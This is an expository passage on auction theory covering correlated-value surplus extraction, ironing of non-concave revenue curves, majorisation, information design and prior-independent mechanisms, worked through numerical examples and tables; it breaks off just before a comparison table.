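- **Risk and limited means.** *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof that extraction fails when bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. It adds that extraction also fails if payments depend only on the bids, as they do in the usual auction formats. In the example, the seller must know the correlation to set the side payments.
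- **Knowledge.** *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) calls these mechanisms primarily theoretical, because the seller must know the joint distribution of values completely.
- **Beliefs.** Each value must come with its own belief about the rival. If some bidders with value 2 had the same belief as those with value 1, their side payments would also average zero and they would keep their gain. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the claim that extraction is nearly always possible to the family of distributions that earlier work considered. In families that allow mixtures of distributions, it is typically impossible.

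Marginal revenue is still useful when values are correlated. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, draw each bidder's demand curve conditional on what the other bidders know. In the example, a bidder would pay 2 with probability 3/4 if the rival's value is 2 but only with probability 1/4 if it is 1, so the curve depends on the rival. The slope of the revenue curve from this demand curve is again a marginal revenue. If the bidders are alike and each bidder's marginal revenue rises with their own information, an ascending auction without a reserve earns the expected value of the highest marginal revenue, as in the independent case.

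The seller must now wait until the end of the auction to set the reserve. In an ascending auction, the prices at which the losers drop out reveal their information. The seller can then work out the last bidder's marginal revenue curve and make a final offer at the price where it reaches zero, or at the last drop-out price if that is higher. Bulow and Klemperer suggest that this may explain why sellers often announce a reserve only at the end.

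If the bidders' information is independent, this procedure is optimal among all mechanisms, even when the bidders care about each other's information. Bulow and Klemperer concede that side payments like those above can earn more if the information is correlated. They cite a result by Lopomo for the usual form of correlation, in which a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. In that case, the ascending auction with a final offer earns the most among mechanisms in which losers pay nothing, only the bidder with the highest signal can win, and the winner's payment never falls as that signal rises.

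## Revenue curves that are not concave

Selling to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue works only if a higher value never comes with a lower marginal revenue. Bulow and Roberts show how this condition can fail in a market of 100 customers who each want one unit. Demand is p = 100 − 2q for the first 20 units and p = 70 − 0.5q after that, where q here is the number of units. Marginal revenue starts at 100 and falls as 100 − 4q until it reaches 20 at the twentieth unit, where it jumps to 50 and then declines as 70 − q.

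Suppose the monopolist has 20 units and no costs. The 20 customers with the highest marginal revenues are those ranked 1 to 14 and 21 to 26, and their marginal revenues total 1,290. To collect this, the monopolist would have to sell to a customer who values a unit at 58 and turn away one who values it at 65. No procedure can do that, because the customer with value 65 can act like the one with value 58. The single price that sells all 20 units is 60, and it earns 1,200.

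### Selling by lottery

The monopolist can earn more than 1,200 by offering a choice. Customers can pay 65 and get a unit for certain, or they can enter a lottery that gives them one chance in three of buying a unit at 55. A customer with a value of 70 is indifferent, because the certain unit gives a gain of 5 and so does a one-third chance of gaining 15. The 15 customers with higher values pay 65, and the 15 customers with values between 55 and 70 enter the lottery for the other five units. Revenue is

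15 × 65 + 5 × 55 = 1,250.

Compared with the single price of 60, five units sell for 5 less. But the top 15 customers each pay 5 more, because a customer who waits for the lower price will probably not get a unit.

The seller earns 1,050 by selling 15 units at 70 and 1,650 by selling 30 units at 55. The straight line between these two points on the revenue curve has slope 40 and passes through 1,250 at 20 units, where the curve is at 1,200. The line touches the curve at both ends, where marginal revenue is also 40. A lottery between any other two points earns less at 20 units. For example, mixing the prices that sell 14 and 26 units earns 1,245.

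Marginal revenue is below 40 between units 15 and 20 and above 40 between units 20 and 30. The area between the curve and 40 is 50 in both ranges, so levelling marginal revenue at 40 from unit 15 to unit 30 does not change total revenue at 15 or 30 units. Economists call this ironing. The levelled curve also describes the choices of a monopolist who has to pay for each unit. If a unit costs 40, selling 15 at 70 or 30 at 55 earns a profit of 450, whereas selling 20 at 60 earns 400. If the cost is slightly higher, the monopolist sells fewer than 15 units, and if it is slightly lower, more than 30.

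For a single bidder, q is again the probability of a sale, and the ironed revenue curve R̄(q) is the smallest concave curve that lies on or above R(q). In *Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) define R̄(q) as the highest average revenue a seller can get by drawing a quantile a at random from a distribution with average q and posting the price v(a). Two prices are always enough, because every point on R̄ lies either on R or on a straight line between two points of R.

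Hartline proves that no menu of offers earns more than the best two-price lottery with the same probability of sale. By the height formula, every menu earns the same as some lottery over posted prices. The average quantile in that lottery is the probability of sale, q, so the menu cannot earn more than R̄(q).

The lottery needs a ban on resale. Without one, a winner who values the unit at 56 would sell it to a loser who values it at 69, and customers who expected this would be less willing to pay 65.

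### Why no auction can earn more

With several bidders, the remedy is to replace each bidder's R by R̄ and sell to the bidder with the highest ironed marginal revenue, R̄′(q), if it is positive. The proof that this is optimal starts from the height formula for a bidder's expected payment,

R(1)·y(1) + ∫(−y′(q))·R(q) dq.

Now put R̄ in place of R. The two curves meet at q = 0 and q = 1, and R̄ is at least as high in between. Since y never rises with q, the substitution can only raise the total, and it raises it by

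∫(−y′(q))·(R̄(q) − R(q)) dq.

Integrating by parts turns the formula with R̄ into ∫R̄′(q)·y(q) dq. So each bidder's expected payment is at most their expected ironed marginal revenue, and the two are equal if y is constant wherever R̄ is above R.

The proposed auction meets this condition. R̄ is concave, so a higher value never lowers a bidder's ironed marginal revenue or their chance of winning. All types on a straight stretch of R̄ have the same ironed marginal revenue, so they tie and beat the same rivals. If the seller breaks ties without looking at the values, y is constant along the stretch. The auction then earns the upper bound, so no other auction can earn more.

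The seller can break ties with a coin toss, but Bulow and Roberts point out that giving the item to whoever comes first in the alphabet works just as well. Under either rule, a bidder's chance of winning does not depend on where their value lies within the stretch.

The proof also shows why ironing is easier on the quantile scale. Ironing levels marginal revenue by averaging it over bidders. In quantiles this is a plain average, which appears as a straight line on the graph of R. In the example, the ten customers with values between 55 and 60 have an average marginal revenue of 45, and the five with values between 60 and 70 have an average of 30, so the average over all fifteen is 40. A plain average over the values from 55 to 70 gives 35, which is wrong because it ignores how many customers are in each range.

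Ironing is older than auction theory. Bulow and Roberts trace it to Hotelling, who worked out a numerical example in 1931 while discussing monopolists who own exhaustible resources, without using the then-new term "marginal revenue". Mussa and Rosen first developed the full procedure in 1978, for a monopolist who sells a product in several qualities. Myerson applied it to auctions in 1981. The last two of his four functions on the quantile scale do the ironing. One is the highest convex curve on or below the integral of the virtual value, and the other is the slope of that curve. His curves are convex, while those of Bulow and Roberts are concave, because he counted quantiles from the lowest value up.

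### The example as an auction

Dividing the quantities by 100 turns the market into a single bidder, whose value has the distribution function

F(v) = 0.02(v − 20) for v from 20 to 60, and F(v) = 0.5 + 0.005v for v from 60 to 100.

Four fifths of such bidders have values spread evenly between 20 and 60, and the rest have values spread evenly between 60 and 100. Marginal revenue is 2v − 70 for values below 60 and 2v − 100 for values above it, so it drops from 50 to 20 as the value rises past 60. The revenue curve peaks at q = 0.7, where the price is 35 and the revenue is 24.5. R̄ is straight from q = 0.15 to q = 0.30, which corresponds to values from 70 down to 55.

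Suppose two such bidders compete. The optimal auction has a reserve of 35 and treats all values between 55 and 70 alike:

| Rival's value | Bidder with a value between 55 and 70 | Bidder with a value above 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35 | Wins and pays 35 | Wins and pays 35 |
| 35 to 55 | Wins and pays the rival's value | Wins and pays the rival's value |
| 55 to 70 | Wins half the time and then pays 55 | Wins and pays 62.5 |
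| Above 70 | Loses | Wins if the higher of the two, and pays the rival's value |

The price of 62.5 follows from the payment formula. Against a rival in the pool, a bidder needs a value of at least 55 to win half the time and at least 70 to win for certain. The bidder therefore pays 55 per unit for the first half of the winning probability and 70 per unit for the second, an average of 62.5. In Hartline's general version, a bidder above the pool who faces k − 1 rivals in it pays 70 − 15/k, so the price against two pooled rivals is 65.

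If the seller breaks ties alphabetically instead, Alice pays 55 when her value is above 70 and Bob's is in the pool, while Bob pays 70 when his value is above 70 and Alice's is in the pool. The average payment is still 62.5.

The natural comparison is a second-price auction with a reserve of 35. Twice the area under R, with the curve flattened beyond its peak, gives its revenue as

2 × (1.467 + 10.167 + 0.3 × 24.5) = 37.97,

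where the terms cover the quantiles from 0 to 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.7, and beyond 0.7. The optimal auction earns twice the area under R̄, flattened in the same way. Its revenue is the winner's average ironed marginal revenue, which would be the same if ties went to the bidder with the higher value. The gain from ironing is therefore twice the area between R̄ and R:

2 × (∫ 200(q − 0.15)² dq + ∫ 50(0.3 − q)² dq) = 2 × (0.0083 + 0.0167) = 0.05,

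where the first integral runs from 0.15 to 0.2 and the second from 0.2 to 0.3.

Ironing raises revenue from 37.97 to 38.02, or about 0.13%. When both bidders are in the pool, which happens in 2.25% of auctions, the seller receives 55 instead of an average of 57.78. When one bidder is above the pool and the other is in it, which happens in 4.5% of auctions, the seller receives 62.5 instead of an average of 60. The gain slightly outweighs the loss because it happens twice as often.

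The monopolist with 20 units gained 50 on 1,200, about 4%, but that capacity is exactly where the gap between R̄ and R is widest. In the auction, the rival's quantile acts as the capacity, and it falls in the range where R̄ exceeds R only 15% of the time. Adding bidders shifts probability towards that range. With five bidders, the gain is about 0.24 on revenue of 56.28, under half a percent.

### When ironing changes nothing, and when it changes a lot of types

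Some revenue curves that are not concave need no ironing. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with v(q) = (1 − q)⁴, where most values are tiny and a few are close to 1. Here R̄ is straight from q = 1/4 to q = 1. But the revenue curve peaks at q = 1/5, so every type on the straight stretch has negative ironed marginal revenue and the seller never sells to them. A second-price auction with a reserve of about 0.41 is optimal, as it would be if the curve were concave. Concavity is therefore a stronger condition than the optimality result needs, and some comparisons of simple mechanisms replace it with a weaker one called quasi-regularity.

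Point masses have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues consider a bidder whose value is exactly 1/2 with probability 1/5 and otherwise uniform on [0,1]. A price just above 1/2 loses all the bidders at the point mass, so R is not concave there. R̄ replaces this part of the curve with a straight line that covers all values from 1/2 to (1 + √3)/4 ≈ 0.683. The pool contains about 35% of bidders, although only 20% have a value of exactly 1/2.

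They suggest reading ironing as rounding. The optimal auction treats everyone in the pool as if their value were 1/2, and R̄ would be the same if their values really were 1/2. The seller's best revenue therefore stays the same if the values in the pool fall to its lower end. In the two-bidder example, too, it would still be 38.02 if every value between 55 and 70 dropped to 55. Chen and colleagues use this interpretation to study auctions that a seller designs from an estimated distribution.

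### Which allocation rules are possible

Ironing derives an allocation rule from a revenue curve. Another approach is to start with the set of all allocation rules that an auction can have and determine what the best one must look like.

Take n alike bidders and an auction that treats them alike. The probability that the winner's quantile is below a is n times the area under y from 0 to a. It cannot exceed the probability that at least one bidder has a quantile below a, which is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. So for every a,

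∫₀ᵃ y(q) dq ≤ (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)/n = ∫₀ᵃ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ dq.

Border proved in 1991 that this condition is also sufficient. Any y that never rises with q and satisfies the inequality for every a is the allocation rule of some auction.

This kind of relation is called majorisation. Let g and h be two functions on [0,1] that never increase with q. Then h majorises g if the area under h from 0 to a is at least the area under g for every a, and the total areas are equal. Roughly, g is a flatter version of h. Weak majorisation drops the requirement that the total areas be equal. The rule under which the highest value always wins is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, and the possible allocation rules are exactly those it weakly majorises. Every other possible rule distinguishes less sharply between strong and weak bidders, sells less often, or both.

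Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, found the extreme points of such sets, meaning the functions that are not an average of two others in the set. An extreme point equals the original function except on certain intervals, where it is constant at the original function's average. Under weak majorisation it may also drop to zero beyond some cut-off. It has this form because one of two constraints must bind at each quantile, so the function is either as steep as majorisation allows or flat and not allowed to rise.

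Expected revenue is linear in y, and a linear function on such a set always reaches its maximum at an extreme point. So for any distribution of values, some optimal auction sells to the highest bidder, apart from any reserve and pooled intervals. With two bidders, a pool from 0.15 to 0.30 replaces 1 − q by its average there, 0.775. This matches a direct count in the example above, since a pooled bidder beats the 70% of rivals below the pool and half of the 15% inside it. With a single bidder, the rule that always sells is already constant, so pooling doesn't change it, and the only extreme points are the cut-offs, which are posted prices.

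The distribution of values then determines which intervals to flatten. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026) derive these intervals from linear programming in a survey also titled *Extreme Points and Majorization*. For any concave curve on or above R, revenue is at most what the highest-value-wins rule would earn if that curve were the revenue curve. The smallest such curve, R̄, gives the lowest of these limits, and the ironed auction reaches it.

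Their survey also shows that the method depends on the direction of the constraint. Some economic problems ask for the best function that majorises a given one, rather than the best function that the given one majorises. The same reasoning then calls for the smallest *convex* curve above a given curve, which usually doesn't exist. Economists have no procedure like ironing for those problems, so they have to guess a solution and verify it.

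When bidders are alike, each extreme point can be implemented by an auction in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and every possible rule is a mixture of extreme points. As Kleiner and colleagues note, a seller who treats the bidders alike therefore loses nothing by requiring honest bidding to be a dominant strategy.

For two bidders with different distributions, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, replace the single fixed benchmark with a condition that links the two allocation rules. With quantiles counted from the bottom (t = 1 − q), a pair of rules is possible exactly when the inverse of one bidder's rule weakly majorises the other bidder's rule. The two rules in Ding's all-pay example, t² and √t, are inverses of each other, so the pair only just satisfies the condition, as it must when the item always sells. Yang and Yang also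 show that for any linear objective, some optimal two-bidder auction is deterministic and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. This is consistent with using the alphabetical tie-break in place of the coin toss.

### Pooling by banning bids

The same steps apply when the objective is not the seller's revenue. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) studies a buyer who wants one unit from several sellers and cannot observe quality before paying. Sellers with low costs tend to supply low quality, so the buyer may prefer a seller with a cost of 50 to one with a cost of 40. But the seller with a cost of 40 can always imitate the other, so the buyer has to pool sellers with costs in that range.

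Zhang shows that the buyer can do this by banning bids in certain gaps. A seller who would have bid inside a gap rounds up to the lowest permitted bid above it, so everyone in the gap ties, and the buyer picks one of them at random. The winner usually receives the second-lowest bid. Sometimes the payment has to be lower, or the tied sellers would bid just below the gap instead. Lopomo, Persico and Villa had already worked out the version with a single floor on bids.

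A seller could run the two-bidder auction above in the same way, by banning bids between 55 and 70. Bidders with values in that range would bid 55. Anyone who bids 70 or more against a rival at 55 would then pay 62.5 instead of 55. A bidder with a value of 68 would gain 5.5 by outbidding the rival but 6.5 on average from the coin toss, so this bidder would bid 55.

### Choosing what bidders learn

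So far the bidders have known their values, and the seller has chosen the auction. Bergemann and colleagues also study a second-price auction without a reserve in which the seller instead chooses how much each bidder learns about their own value. A bidder who learns only that their value lies in a certain range bids the average value over that range.

Let W(q) be bidders' expected values, ranked from highest to lowest, after they learn what the seller reveals. The bidders with the highest expected values cannot expect more, on average, than the same share of bidders with the highest true values, and the overall average cannot change. This means that v majorises W. Conversely, any W that v majorises is possible.

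The seller's revenue is the average second-highest bid. Write G(q) for the probability that at least two of the n bidders have quantiles below q. Then

revenue = W(1) + ∫(−W′(q))·G(q) dq.

This is the height formula again, with W in place of the allocation rule and G in place of the revenue curve. The seller should therefore pool values wherever the smallest concave curve above G is higher than G. Near q = 0, G grows like q², because two bidders must both have quantiles of at most q. G is therefore convex at first, and the smallest concave curve above it starts with a straight line from the origin. So the seller should pool the highest values and tell every other bidder their exact value.

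Whereas the distribution of values decides which types to pool in the optimal auction, whatever the number of bidders, here only the number of bidders matters. For three bidders G(q) = 3q² − 2q³, and the line from the origin touches it at q = 3/4. The last two columns of the table give the revenue when values are uniform on [0,1]:

| Bidders | Share of bidders to pool | Average number in the pool | Revenue, bidders know their values | Revenue, top values pooled |
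|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| 5 | 42% | 2.08 | 0.667 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 19% | 1.93 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

Bergemann and colleagues show that the average number of bidders in the pool lies between 1.79 and 2.25, no matter how many take part. Pooling changes the price only if at least two bidders are in the pool, and then the price is the pool's average value. With exactly two, that average is higher than the lower of their values, so the seller gains. With many, the second-highest value would have been well above the average, so the seller loses. These effects balance when the pool has about two bidders.

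With two bidders, the seller should tell them nothing about their values. Both then bid 1/2, and the seller earns 0.5. The most any auction can earn from two such bidders who know their values is 5/12. The bidders gain nothing on average, and half the time the item goes to the bidder with the lower value. Maximising the bidders' gains instead requires pooling low values. With five bidders, those with values in the lowest three quarters of the distribution should learn only that their values are in that range.

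A seller who can choose both the information and the auction should always pool some bidders. Suppose the seller pools those in a short range of quantiles of width h. Some of them now win too often and others not often enough. The resulting loss is of order h³, because the width of the range, the differences in marginal revenue within it, and the differences in the chance of winning are each of order h. But everyone above the range now pays a little more, because the price of their nearest cheaper alternative depends on the average value in the range instead of the lowest. That gain is of order h², so it exceeds the loss when the range is short enough. In the example with v(q) = (1 − q)⁴ and five bidders, the best symmetric scheme sorts bidders into two groups, high and low.

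Few sellers have this much control over what bidders know, and Bergemann and colleagues say that the information designer is often best understood as a metaphor. An outside observer usually cannot tell how well bidders know their own values. Solving the problem for every mix of aims gives the full range of revenues and bidders' gains that a second-price auction could produce, whatever the bidders know.

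## Comparing mechanisms when bidders are alike

To run the optimal auction, a seller must know where the revenue curve peaks, and many sellers do not. Hartline gives the example of spacecraft. Perhaps five organisations in the world would buy one, so interviewing all of them would give a seller only five data points. Such a seller can use a mechanism that needs little or no knowledge of the distribution, though it may earn less than the optimal auction. The usual measure of such a mechanism is its guaranteed share, the smallest fraction of the optimal revenue that it earns on any distribution in a given class. In this section all bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution, which is regular unless stated otherwise.

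### The triangle under the peak

A concave revenue curve lies on or above the triangle with corners at its peak, (0,0) and (1,0). The triangle has base 1 and height R(q*), so

∫R(q) dq ≥ R(q*)/2.

The second-price auction with two bidders and no reserve earns twice the area under the revenue curve, so it earns at least R(q*), the monopoly revenue from one bidder. In the running example, the auction earns 1/3 and the monopoly revenue is 1/4. For exponential values, the auction earns 1/2 and the monopoly revenue is 0.368.

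Suppose the seller faces one bidder and has seen one sample value drawn from the same distribution. If the seller posts the sample as the price, the price's quantile is uniform, so the expected revenue is the average height of the curve, which is the area under it. Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan used the triangle to prove that the seller earns at least half of the monopoly revenue this way, without knowing anything else. The two results are closely related, because in the two-bidder auction each bidder faces the other's value as a price.

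The median price also earns at least half. It sells with probability 1/2, so its revenue is R(1/2). The sides of the triangle give

R(q) ≥ R(q*)·q/q* for q up to q*, and R(q) ≥ R(q*)·(1 − q)/(1 − q*) beyond it.

A price with sale probability 1/2 earns at least half the monopoly revenue, wherever the revenue curve peaks. More generally, Azar, Daskalakis and colleagues (2012) proved in *Optimal and Efficient Parametric Auctions* that a price with sale probability q earns at least the smaller of q and 1 − q times the monopoly revenue. A seller who knows only that a price leads to a sale between a quarter and three quarters of the time can therefore expect at least a quarter of the monopoly revenue from it. They argue that this kind of knowledge may be easier to get than a sample, because people often cannot say how much something is worth to them but can say whether they would buy it at a given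 price.

### Why these guarantees stop at one half

The limiting triangular curve R(q) = 1 − q makes all three bounds tight. The best price for one bidder earns almost 1, while the area under the curve and its height at the median are both 1/2. The two-bidder second-price auction earns 1, but the optimal revenue from two bidders approaches 2. At a very high price p, each bidder is willing to pay p with probability 1/(p + 1). Both are almost never willing at once, so the seller earns nearly 1 from each.

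A seller who posts a fixed multiple of the sample can't guarantee more than half the optimal revenue. Under R(q) = 1 − q, a price of p earns p/(p + 1), which rises with p, so any multiple below 1 earns less than half. Any multiple above 1 fails when all values lie between 1 and 1 + ε for a tiny ε, because the price is above every bidder's value and the item never sells. Azar and colleagues use the same two kinds of distribution to prove that no deterministic price based only on the median guarantees more than half. Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden proved the corresponding limit for deterministic prices based on one sample.

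### One more bidder

Bulow and Klemperer proved that the comparison between two bidders and one extends to any number of bidders. If values come from a regular distribution, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n bidders. Hartline credits the following short proof to Kirkegaard.

When a seller with n + 1 bidders must always sell the item, the best auction sells to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue, even if that marginal revenue is negative. If the bidders are alike and regular, this is the bidder with the highest value, so the second-price auction without a reserve is the best auction that always sells.

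Another way to guarantee a sale is to run the optimal auction with the first n bidders and, if nobody wins, give the item to the last bidder for free. This earns the optimal revenue from n bidders, so the second-price auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least that much.

In the running example, the optimal auction earns 5/12 from two bidders, and a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1/2 from three. With exponential values the figures are 0.67 and 0.83. Hartline concludes from the theorem that a reserve price may leave the seller worse off than no reserve if it drives away even one bidder. This can happen because people take part only if they expect to gain enough from the auction, and a reserve price reduces those gains.

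When the seller has k identical items, the argument requires k extra bidders, because the seller may have up to k items to give away. One extra bidder is not enough. Suppose n + 1 bidders with values uniform on [0,1] compete for n items. The n winners each pay the lowest value, which averages 1/(n + 2), so total revenue averages about 1 for large n. With only n bidders, a seller who offers each of them an item at a price of 1/2 earns n/4 on average.

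### The guaranteed share with n bidders

The theorem also guarantees that, without attracting another bidder, a second-price auction with n alike bidders earns at least (n − 1)/n of the optimal revenue. In the optimal auction for n alike bidders, each bidder contributes 1/n of the revenue on average. A seller with only n − 1 bidders can run this auction by drawing the missing bidder's value at random and keeping the item if the imaginary bidder wins. This earns (n − 1)/n of the optimal revenue from n bidders, so the optimal auction for n − 1 bidders earns at least that much. By the theorem, the second-price auction with n bidders earns at least as much as the optimal auction for n − 1 bidders.

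The second-price auction cannot guarantee more than a share (n − 1)/n of the optimal revenue across all regular distributions. With R(q) = 1 − q, it earns ∫n(n − 1)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ dq = n − 1 without a reserve price, while its revenue with a reserve approaches the optimum, n, as the reserve rises.

| Bidders | Guaranteed share | Share with uniform values on [0,1] | Share with exponential values |
|---|---|---|---|
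| 2 | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 91% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A sample can take the place of the extra bidder. Suppose the seller has n bidders and uses one sample as the reserve in a second-price auction. Each bidder then faces the highest of n other draws, exactly as in a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders. The seller collects from only n of those n + 1 bidders, and so earns n/(n + 1) of that auction's revenue. Since the auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least the optimal revenue from n bidders, the seller is guaranteed at least n/(n + 1) of the optimum. With two bidders, a single sample raises the guarantee from 1/2 to 2/3, and with one bidder it gives the familiar 1/2.

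### Curves that are not concave

None of these guarantees holds for every distribution. Suppose each bidder's value is 10,000 with probability 1/100 and 1 otherwise. With a single bidder, a price of 10,000 earns 100 on average, while the median price of 1 earns 1. Using one sampled value as the price earns 1.99, because the sample is nearly always 1. A second-price auction with two bidders earns 1 unless both have the high value, so it averages just under 2. It needs sixteen bidders to earn as much as the best posted price earns from one. If the high value is instead N² and has probability 1/N, the best price earns N while the two-bidder auction still earns less than 2, so the auction's revenue can be an arbitrarily small share of the best price's.

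The revenue curve in this example rises to 100 at q = 0.01, drops almost to zero and then climbs slowly to 1, far below the right side of the triangle. The left side always lies under the curve, even when the curve is not concave, because the value at any quantile below q* is at least the monopoly price, so R(q) is at least q times that price. An assumption such as concavity is needed only to ensure that the right side also lies under the curve.

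Feng and Jin (2024), in *Beyond Regularity*, use this to weaken the regularity assumption. They call a distribution quasi-regular if the average marginal revenue of all values up to v never falls as v rises. On the graph, this means the line from a point on the curve to (1,0) never gets less steep as the point moves right, so the curve never drops below the right side of the triangle.

For example, take the equal-revenue distribution and raise every value below 2 to 2. The revenue curve is flat at 1 up to q = 1/2, then follows the line 2q up to a height of 2. The curve isn't concave, but the distribution is quasi-regular. A second-price auction with two bidders earns 2.5 in expectation, more than the 2 that the best posted price earns from one bidder. Feng and Jin stress that such cases are ordinary, since imposing a minimum value is enough to make a regular distribution irregular.

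The one-sample guarantee of one half carries over to a single quasi-regular bidder. With several such bidders, a second-price auction with one extra bidder still earns at least as much as the best second-price auction with a single reserve. But the optimal auction may pool some bidders and earn more than either, and in some cases the auction with the extra bidder earns only about 68% as much as the optimal one.

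### One price for everyone

A seller who knows the distribution might still prefer to post one price to all n bidders, because this is simpler than an auction. The revenue curve bounds how much revenue the seller loses by doing so. If the bidders are alike and an auction treats them the same way, each wins with some average probability x of at most 1/n, and the seller earns at most R(x) from each.

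Suppose the curve peaks at 1/n or later. The optimal revenue is then at most n·R(1/n), which equals the price v(1/n). If the seller posts that price, each bidder accepts with probability 1/n, so the item sells with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ and the seller earns at least that share of the optimal revenue. If the curve peaks earlier, posting the monopoly price earns at least as large a share. This guaranteed share is 3/4 for two bidders and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as n grows. With two bidders, the best posted price earns about 92% of the optimal revenue for both uniform and exponential values.

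Feng and Jin report that when bidders are alike but their value distribution is not regular, the best single price guarantees half of the optimal revenue. A second-price auction with the best single reserve does too. Knowing the distribution thus protects the seller in cases like the one with the rare value of 10,000, where mechanisms that ignore the distribution can lose nearly all of the optimal revenue.

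### Randomised auctions that guarantee more than half

Fu, Immorlica, Lucier and Strack showed in *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* that a prior-independent auction, one whose rules do not depend on the distribution of bidders' values, can guarantee more revenue from two regular bidders than the second-price auction does. Researchers had conjectured for some years that this was impossible.

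They began by working out which distributions are bad for the second-price auction. The monopoly reserve in effect flattens the revenue curve beyond its peak. The area that this adds is at most that of a triangle with base 1 − q* and height R(q*). The second-price auction, which earns twice the area under the original curve, therefore loses at most (1 − q*)·R(q*). The optimal revenue is at least (2 − q*)·R(q*), which is twice the area under the left side of the triangle and the flat line. The second-price auction's share is therefore at least

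1/(2 − q*).

This share is close to one half only if q* is close to zero, meaning that most of the revenue comes from rare high values. The share is at least 2/3 if the peak is at q* = 1/2, and at least 61% under the monotone-hazard-rate condition, which implies that q* is at least 1/e.

When q* is tiny, the two values are usually far apart, and the seller can often charge the higher bidder much more than the second-highest bid. Under R(q) = 1 − q, offering the higher bidder twice the second-highest bid earns 4(1 − ln 2) ≈ 1.23, while the second-price auction earns 1. The same offer earns nothing if the two values are nearly equal. Fu and his co-authors therefore run the second-price auction with probability 0.85 and double the price with probability 0.15. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. The mixture guarantees 51.2% of the optimal revenue from two bidders, and similar mixtures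 improve on (n − 1)/n for every n.

According to *Learning in repeated auctions*, Allouah and Besbes raised the two-bidder guarantee to 51.9%. Hartline, Johnsen and Li then found the best possible mixture in *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization*. It runs the second-price auction with probability 0.806 and otherwise offers the higher bidder the item at 2.447 times the second-highest bid. This mixture guarantees 52.4%.

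The proof treats the problem as a game between the seller, who chooses an auction, and an adversary, who chooses the distribution that minimizes the seller's share of the optimal revenue. Against a triangular distribution whose revenue curve peaks at height 1 at quantile q*, the second-price auction earns 1 for every q*, while the optimum is 2 − q*. Charging a higher price earns more than the second-price auction when q* is very small and less when it is larger. The two earn the same at q* ≈ 0.093, where each earns 1/1.907 of the optimum. There the seller gains nothing by changing how it mixes them, and running the second-price auction with probability 0.806 ensures that the adversary gains nothing by moving the peak. The rest of the proof rules out better auctions and worse regular distributions. Some steps rely on numerical calculation.

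This optimality result covers scale-invariant auctions in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy. An auction is scale invariant if the winner stays the same when all bids are multiplied by the same number. This seems natural for a seller who doesn't know how large the values are, and Allouah and Besbes conjectured that requiring it doesn't worsen the best achievable guarantee. Nobody had proved this when Hartline and Johnsen (2021), in *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms*, looked for a limit on performance that applies even to auctions that are not scale invariant.

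Their method compares two ways of drawing the values that produce the same bids. Both start with a random scale z. The two values are then drawn either uniformly between 0 and z or from an equal-revenue distribution that starts at z. With suitable weights on z, each pair of values is as likely under one as under the other. An auction sees only the bids, so its average revenue is the same in both cases and cannot exceed the lower of the two optimal revenues. The ratio of the lower optimal revenue to the higher one therefore limits the fraction that any auction can guarantee. The weights must first be cut off so that their total is finite, and the resulting limit is 18/23, or about 78%. Without scale invariance, the best guarantee for two bidders therefore lies between 52.4% and 78%.

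### Prices from one or two samples

Randomisation also helps a seller with one bidder and one sample, but much less. With two bidders, the second-price auction earns close to half the optimal revenue only when q* is tiny. With one bidder, using the sample as the price earns half for every triangular curve, because the triangle's area is half its height wherever the peak is. The seller must therefore improve on two opposite cases at once. When values are nearly equal, the bidder's value exceeds the sample only half the time, and a slightly lower price would nearly always sell. When q* is tiny, a higher price is better.

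Fu and his co-authors usually post the sample as the price, but occasionally double it or cut it by 1%. They prove a guarantee of 0.5 + 5 × 10⁻⁹. They did not try to find the best probabilities, and they call the improvement mainly theoretical, but it shows that the limit of one half applies only to deterministic prices.

A second sample helps far more. The natural rule, described earlier, is to post the lower sample as the price unless the higher one is more than twice as large, because that choice would have earned more revenue from the two sampled values.

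A long case-by-case proof first showed that this rule guarantees 50.9%. Daskalakis and Zampetakis then expressed the search for the worst distribution as semidefinite programs, optimisation problems that computers can solve efficiently. They proved a guarantee of 55.8% for a rounded version of the rule and found a distribution for which the original rule earns at most 64.2%.

Ahunbay and Vetta narrowed the range by searching over revenue curves instead of prices. They divide the quantile scale into short intervals, and a solver chooses the heights of the curve, subject to concavity. For each pair of intervals, a yes-or-no variable records whether one value is more than twice the other, which determines the sample the seller posts as the price. This gives a mixed-integer linear program with more than a thousand such variables. By solving versions that underestimate the revenue, they prove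 that the rule always earns at least 59.14% of the optimum. The solver also found a curve on which the rule earns at most 61.04%.

The next table compares these prices for one bidder. The percentages are shares of the monopoly revenue.

| Distribution | Median price | One sample | Two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| Exponential | 94% | 68% | 75% |
| Limiting triangular, R(q) = 1 − q | 50% | 50% | 65% |
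| Nearly equal values | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Guaranteed for every regular distribution | 50% | 50% | between 59.1% and 61.0% |

The two distributions that are worst for one sample aren't the worst for two. With two samples, the worst revenue curves lie somewhere between these extremes, which is why a computer search was useful.

### Guaranteed shares and ordinary distributions

A mechanism's guaranteed share is a minimum, and the mechanism with the highest guarantee may not earn the most from a seller's actual bidders. The two randomised auctions for two bidders illustrate this. The percentages are shares of the optimal revenue.

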